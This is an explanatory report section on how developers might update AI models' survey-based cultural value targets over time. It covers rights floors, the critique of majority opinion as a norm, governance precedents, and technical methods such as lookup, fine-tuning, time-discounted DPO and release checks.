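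The size of the floor is also a compromise. A floor that covers religion, sexuality, gender and the political system would include many of the questions people disagree on most and leave little of importance to settle by survey, but one that covers only torture and slavery would not block most reversals. A small floor is easier to justify to people with different beliefs. For each item, a developer should be able to name the treaty or law behind it and say whether the country in question has accepted it.

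The floor should apply only to behaviour. A model that declines to promote army rule must still report accurately how many Bangladeshis approve of it.

### Survey majorities are not norms

All these options assume that a national majority has some authority over how a model behaves, an assumption several critics reject. People who tell an interviewer that they approve of army rule are answering a question about government, not about how an AI assistant should discuss army rule with someone who disagrees.

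Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence about what matters to people and shouldn't themselves be the target. Even if most users said they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should. Majorities can also overlook harm. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes in a model's answers, training on the average rating will teach the model to produce them.

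They suggest aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows a user's values. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the right answer, and it leaves room for the user's values to change without manipulating the user. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help a user harm someone. Under this approach, a Bangladeshi student who asks about army rule should get the same careful help in 2026 as in 1996, whatever the majority thinks.

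Others look for authority in fair procedures. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to discover the true morality. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, build on this to argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come from a fair process. According to a lecture abstract published by Oxford Talks, the usual alternatives, such as following the user's intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, overlook the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. A survey doesn't meet that need either, because it records how many people object without offering them a justification.

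Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values but says that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Someone must decide who takes part, what they discuss and how they reach a decision. The result also goes out of date. The principles a citizens' assembly agrees on in 2026 reflect the people who attended, so they need a date and a plan for revision, just as survey results do.

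Anthropologists object to the idea that anyone can store a culture as a list of opinions. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only a wink sends a message, and an observer has to know the situation to tell them apart. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment exists only in particular conversations, where users judge whether an answer makes sense in their situation. They recommend studying real use and asking people from different backgrounds for feedback. AlKhamissi and colleagues want communities to help design and check cultural tests, and want the tests to record where people within a culture disagree.

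These objections are strong when a developer uses a survey to decide how a model should behave, but much weaker when the model has to describe a population. A charity planning a vaccination campaign needs to know how many people trust doctors now, and neither a fair procedure nor a close study of 20 conversations will provide that number. A good assistant also needs facts about local norms. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends an evening at a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol.

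A developer can update a model's facts about public opinion as soon as reliable data arrive, and require a separate, public decision before changing how the model treats people. This separation is helpful but incomplete, because a model trained on data showing that a view is rare may treat a user who holds it as eccentric.

### Political choices that look technical

Much of the politics of updating a target is in settings that a small technical team could choose without any public discussion.

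A country can look more or less democratic depending on which questions interviewers ask. In 2002, Albanians gave more pro-democratic answers about democracy than about rule by a strong leader, so a developer who includes only one of those questions is also choosing how pro-democratic the model's target for Albania will be.

A fixed schedule may introduce a new target just before or after an election. Requiring a minimum change before updating can also hide changes of opinion in small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and its support for a policy rises from 30% to 70%. National support rises by only 4 points, so a developer who ignores changes of less than 5 points will miss the shift.

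The WVS reports Hong Kong separately from mainland China. If a developer combined the two samples, weighted by population, Hong Kong would make up about 0.5% of the total and its opinions would have almost no effect on the result. The same already happens to regions and language groups that have no separate sample.

Suppose 90% of a minority and 30% of everyone else support teaching in the minority's language. If the minority is a tenth of the population, national support is 36%, and the model will treat the policy as unpopular. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the figure to 60%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people whom a decision affects most, partly because they often know more about its effects, and would consider a veto in some cases. That is reasonable for decisions about behaviour, but it would be inaccurate for a developer to report 60% as the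 national level of support.

National values surveys usually interview only adults. Someone born in 2010 was too young for a 2024 survey but may, at 26, be using models fitted to its results. Even among adults, the choice of weights can determine which view has a majority. Suppose adults under 30 make up a quarter of all adults, and 70% of them support a policy, compared with 40% of older adults. Overall support is 47.5%. If a developer weighted people by the years they have left to live, assuming 50 for the younger group and 25 for the older, support would be 52%.

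None of these settings has a neutral value. The usual choices, such as giving each adult within existing borders one vote, are a good place to start because they are familiar and easy to explain. A developer who departs from them should publish the results under both the usual method and the new one, so readers can see what difference the choice makes.

### Existing procedures and who can object

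No major developer has announced a public procedure for updating national survey targets. The closest precedents are companies' documents describing how their AI should behave, public consultations about AI, and the rules government statisticians follow when revising their figures.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of 29 October 2026, which organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries within which companies that build on its models can direct them, and users can direct the models within the limits set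 by OpenAI and those companies.

Because each version of OpenAI's Model Spec is dated, outsiders can compare them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but criticised many of its new examples as too easy to guide difficult cases. Publishing a survey target with its earlier versions would allow the same scrutiny.

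For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed some passages where they did not. OpenAI says it reviewed the suggestions internally before making changes, so the company decided which objections to act on.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, and otherwise relies mainly on the model's judgement. The prohibitions work like a fixed floor, but they cover extreme harms rather than the full range of human rights. Anthropic expects to revise the document and has sought comments from outside experts and Claude models, but it makes the final decision. In an earlier experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed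 and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic later used that work to add a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped run that experiment, also organises Global Dialogues. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and react to one another's statements. Repeating the exercise can show whether attitudes are changing, and critics can challenge the project's conclusions because it publishes its data. But developers have no duty to act on the results.

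A worldwide sample of 1,000 is also too small to represent individual countries. Bangladesh has about 2% of the world's population, so a proportional sample would include about 20 Bangladeshis, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Consultations of this size can suggest general principles, but they can't replace a national survey.

Statistical offices have the most developed rules for revising published numbers. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis issues three estimates of economic growth for each quarter, about a month apart, and normally revises earlier years each September. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, offices should announce release dates in advance and give notice of major revisions and changes of method. Announcing dates in advance makes it hard to delay an embarrassing figure. A developer without such a rule could postpone a new survey target until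 one of its models scored well on it.

People who disagree with official statistics can respond to consultations on methods. In the United Kingdom, they can also complain to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which is separate from the offices that produce the figures and can publicly criticise their work. Statisticians measure unemployment but don't decide what the government should do about it. By contrast, an AI developer may choose the survey, set the target, train the model and publish the score, with nobody outside the company able to stop a mistake at any stage.

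A developer could adopt several of these safeguards cheaply. It could announce its update rule before survey results come out, publish each proposed change in the languages of the country concerned, and allow two months for objections. It would then have to answer them in writing. Factual corrections could go ahead in the meantime, but changes in how the model treats people would wait. For the most serious disputes, such as whether a question belongs in the rights floor, an outside panel with members from that country should be able to send the decision back, because otherwise the people affected could only comment on it.

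## Putting an updated target into a model

A developer can put a new target into a model by letting the model look up the new figures, fine-tuning it on them, giving older data less weight in training, or training a new model from scratch. Lookup is best for facts about public opinion because it is quick and easy to undo. Lookup is less dependable for changing how a model treats people, which usually takes training.

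| Route | Delay | Cost | How to undo it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Hours | Low, plus a little for every question | Restore the old record | Which record the model received for each answer |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | A short training run and tests | Return to a saved copy | The training data, and answers before and after |
| Less weight on old data | That of the training run it belongs to | Almost nothing beyond that run | Return to a saved copy, or train again with other weights | The date and weight of every example |
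| Full retraining | Months | By far the highest | Keep the old model in service | The training data, but not which change caused a new answer |

The delays are rough estimates and assume that the new figures are ready to use.

### Looking up a dated record

*Align on the Fly* (2023) is an early example of lookup. It introduced On-the-fly Preference Optimization (OPO), which involves no training despite its name. The researchers collected 957,778 rules, nearly all of them Chinese laws, with a few thousand from school textbooks, professional codes and a database of social norms. OPO then works in three steps:

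1. A program turns each rule, and the user's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the rules closest in meaning to the question. For legal questions, it searches only national laws and those of the province the question mentions.
3. It adds these rules to the prompt, and the model answers.

To change a rule, a developer edits the collection, and the change applies from the next question.

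The researchers tested 15 models. On computer-written questions about Chinese law, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.7% with search. It reached 97.8% when they supplied the exact rule behind each question, so imperfect searching lowered accuracy by about 3 points. On everyday social norms, which are closer to what a values survey covers, GPT-4 gained less than half a point, and XuanYuan-70B fell from 53.4% to 49.8%.

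OPO was meant to keep up with changing values, but its experiments used a fixed collection of rules, so they don't show what happens when a new rule contradicts an old one. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) addresses this by giving each norm a time stamp and setting rules for conflicts. In one example, Karli tells an AI agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later tells it not to share her medical records. The later, broader ban cancels the earlier instruction. If she had stated the ban first, the instruction to share would have created an exception to it.

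When a new national survey of India is added to a store of survey results, its figure should replace the old national figure as the current one, but it should not replace an older figure for Tamil speakers. The store should also keep the old national figure, which is still the right answer to a question about the past.

Lookup has since spread to cultural alignment. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025), for example, cites a system called ValuesRAG. *CORAL* (2026) describes how such systems often fail because local evidence is missing or globally common sources crowd it out. Rewording the search doesn't solve this. A survey store can avoid much of the problem by matching the country, question and year exactly, and by returning "no record" when nothing matches.

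Researchers disagree about whether lookup can update values. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists facts among the things lookup can update, but says that values and preferences require further training. OPO's results suggest that this view is too strict, since rules in a prompt did change some models' answers to moral questions. But a lookup affects only the conversations that trigger it. If a French user asks for help with a household budget, the system has no obvious reason to search for French views on the environment, so any slant from older training data will remain.

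### Fine-tuning on the new answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as survey questions paired with their new response distributions. The model can then use what it has learned without a search.

A model fine-tuned on survey data may learn less about a country than its score suggests. To check this, *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with a control trained on shuffled country data. The control could learn how people generally answer, but not how Germans differ from Nigerians. The properly trained model was more sensitive to the country in the prompt, so it had learned more than how people generally answer, but its answers also became less varied.

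This loss of variety can differ greatly between countries. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested models on six World Values Survey questions left out of their training. Its measure of the remaining spread in answers was 0.87 for the United Kingdom and 0.70 for the Netherlands, but only 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. An update could therefore get Nigeria's average right while making Nigerians seem to agree with each other far more than they do.

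A model's average answer is also easier to measure reliably than how well the model represents a population. *Population Fidelity* (2026) fine-tuned models towards Germany or Mexico and measured each result three times. In all 24 comparisons for each country, the three measurements agreed on whether the average answer had moved closer to the target. They agreed less often on whether the model represented the population better, doing so in 23 of the 24 comparisons for Germany and 18 of the 24 for Mexico. A developer who measured only once could therefore conclude that a model represented Mexico's population better when it actually represented it worse.

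Fine-tuning on survey answers may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about concrete situations, such as family conflicts. People's general survey answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in a situation, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Developers who want to change a model's behaviour therefore need examples of the behaviour they want.

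### Giving old data less weight

Developers often train models on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, an answer a person preferred and one they rejected. A collection built up over years will contain preference drift. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives a choice from 2018 the same weight as one from 2026 and treats any contradiction between them as noise.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO), which gives older choices less weight. It has four steps:

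1. Record the time t at which a person made each choice. The present is T.
2. Calculate the margin h, which is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than a fixed reference copy of the model does.
3. Turn the margin into a loss, −log σ(h), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the model favours the wrong answer.
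4. Multiply the loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1, and add up the results for all pairs.

total loss = sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log σ(h))

Training adjusts the model to reduce this total. With yearly steps and γ = 0.8, last year's choices have a weight of 1 and those from two years ago 0.8. Choices from eight years ago have a weight of 0.8^7, or about 0.21, so it takes nearly five of them to equal one from last year.

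#### Less lag, but less data

A smaller γ makes the data more current but leaves the model with less to learn from. The standard measure of this loss is the effective number of examples, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs from each of the past ten years:

| γ | Weight of eight-year-old pairs | Average age of the data in years | Effective number of pairs |
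|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1.00 | 5.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 3.8 | 7,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 3,000 |

Going from ordinary DPO to γ = 0.5 cuts the average age by 3.5 years, but makes random error about 1.8 times as large.

The best γ depends on how fast preferences change. For a simplified type of model, Son and colleagues derive:

γ = 1 − √(B ÷ (dT))

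Here B is an upper limit on the total drift, d is the number of features the model uses, and T is the number of time steps. Faster drift calls for a smaller γ. But the formula requires the developer to know B in advance and gives one γ for all questions. Opinion on some questions barely moves for decades, so a γ that suits fast-changing topics would discard useful data on the stable ones. Developers could set γ separately for each topic.

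Discounting answers by date can also underweight countries with no recent survey. With γ = 0.8, an Argentine answer from 2017 has 26% of the weight of an Indian answer from 2023. The model would learn less about Argentina, although the 2017 answers are the best available. A developer can prevent this by rescaling the weights so that each country has the same total.

The choice of data also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two widely used preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took almost the same stance. People may have chosen between them for clarity or style, so giving less weight to the older pairs in such a dataset would do little to update a model's values.

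#### The opinion test

To test NS-DPO on opinions, Son and colleagues used a dataset of survey answers from several countries. They divided 10,000 preference pairs into 100 time steps. The first third followed American opinion, the last third followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the middle third moved gradually from one to the other. They then tested whether Llama-2-7B could pick the final country's preferred answer to questions it had not seen.

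NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Adding the time step to the prompt did not meaningfully help, even though the model had seen these labels in training.

The researchers used a γ of 0.95, which puts about 82% of the total weight on the last third of the data, so some improvement was to be expected. The opinion test did not include the simpler method of discarding everything before the last third. In a separate simulation without a language model, discarding old data eventually reached similar accuracy, but it took more training steps and was more sensitive to the choice of cut-off. NS-DPO also matched ordinary training when there was no drift, so using it unnecessarily may do little harm.

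The opinion test simulated drift by switching the target from the United States to Japan, and the researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. Real opinion often moves less than that, and sometimes reverses. Newer research still relies on simulated drift. *PEARL* (2026), which tests a method for selectively forgetting old preferences, reversed the preferences of 75% of users over three rounds and then held them fixed. Its method finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one.

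No published study seems to compare update methods on successive survey waves. Saha et al. and Daryani et al. use real waves to test existing models but don't update them. Pi, Miao et al. trained models on earlier waves to predict a later one, which tests forecasting. A direct test would train a model on one wave, update copies of it by different methods using part of the next wave, and compare the copies on the rest.

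### Retraining from the start

Full retraining gives a model newer text as well as a new target, but Wu and colleagues consider it too expensive to do often. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) says that even repeating all of the alignment training is impractical when only a particular norm or rule needs correcting.

Companies train new models anyway, so adding the current target to a planned training run takes little extra work. The main danger is that developers will forget to do this. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model on new survey answers from Bangladesh in March, and another of its teams builds the next model from the old target file in June, the new model will lack the update. Keeping all targets, with their dates, in one store that every training run must use prevents this.

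### What can go wrong

A model can lose earlier abilities when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. An update about family values could therefore make a model less safe in unrelated conversations.

Some of this loss may be reversible. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) describes cases in which the knowledge remains in the model but training has disrupted its link to the output. A bad test result after an update doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, but the developer should still not release the model.

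Continual alignment is the name for repeatedly updating a model's values while keeping what it has already learned. *LifeAlign* (2025) proposes one such method. *Beyond Static Models* describes the general approach with a formula, which in simplified form is:

total loss = loss on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier behaviour

A larger penalty weight λ protects more of the model's old behaviour, including some survey answers the developer wants to change. If λ is high and the penalty applies to everything, the model will keep its old answers about the country. The developer should apply the penalty only to safety, general skills and questions whose targets have not changed.

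Training a model on one opinion can shift its answers about others. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to move models along each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map by altering their internal activity. It found that the two axes were entangled inside the models, which limits how far a developer can change one alone. A model updated to reflect declining religious belief might also start to overstate support for gender equality, even if that support hadn't changed in the survey.

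A model that learns the 2018 figures for Bangladesh may also give them for 1996. Discounting older data makes this more likely because it reduces their influence on the model. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model needs some record of a society's history to represent how it has changed. A developer can include dated examples from every survey wave in the training data, but time labels did not help in the NS-DPO test, so it is safer to keep the old records available for lookup as well.

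Training an updated target into a model changes only the new version, while a shared lookup store can supply the target to every version that connects to it. Older versions stay in use because businesses often keep a version they have tested, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it indefinitely. Developers should therefore publish which target each version uses and include the old versions when they report alignment scores.

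### A release check

Before releasing an updated model, the developer should compare it with the previous version on three groups of questions.

- **Changed items** have a new target. The updated model should be closer to it, including on questions that the developer left out of training. Otherwise, the model may only have memorised the answers.
- **Unchanged items** have the same target as before, in the updated country and in others. The model's answers should stay about the same.
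- **Past years** test the historical record. When the prompt names 1996, the model should still be as close to the 1996 result as before.

Before wave 8 arrives, the developer can do a trial run with the stable and strongly shifted pairs in Saha and colleagues' benchmark.

The developer also needs to check general abilities and safety. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on tests unrelated to the update:

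forgetting = average score before − average score after

The average can hide a serious loss. If a model's score falls by 0.20 on one of ten tests and stays the same on the others, average forgetting is only 0.02. Each important test, especially for safety, therefore needs its own limit on how far the score can fall.

In this invented example, the first three rows show the average normalised Wasserstein distance from the survey result, so lower is better:

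| Test | Old version | Updated version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed items | 0.16 | 0.07 | No higher than 0.08 | Pass |
| Unchanged items | 0.06 | 0.06 | Rise of 0.01 | Pass |
| Past years | 0.09 | 0.15 | Rise of 0.01 | Fail |
| General ability score | 0.81 | 0.80 | Fall of 0.01 | Pass |

The updated model has learned the new answers by overwriting the old ones. A developer who tested only the latest wave would have missed this and released the model. The developer should either add dated examples from earlier waves or send historical questions to the lookup store, then run the whole check again.

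As in an audit, the developer should set the limits in advance and use several prompt wordings. The limits should be larger than the differences between two tests of the same model. The check should also compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the survey answers in each country.

Which items should stay unchanged depends on why the developer adopted the new target. If the developer meant the Bangladeshi figures only to update the model's description of public opinion, the model's help with a student's essay on army rule should not change. If that help becomes more favourable to army rule, the developer should return to the saved copy and supply the new figures by lookup instead.
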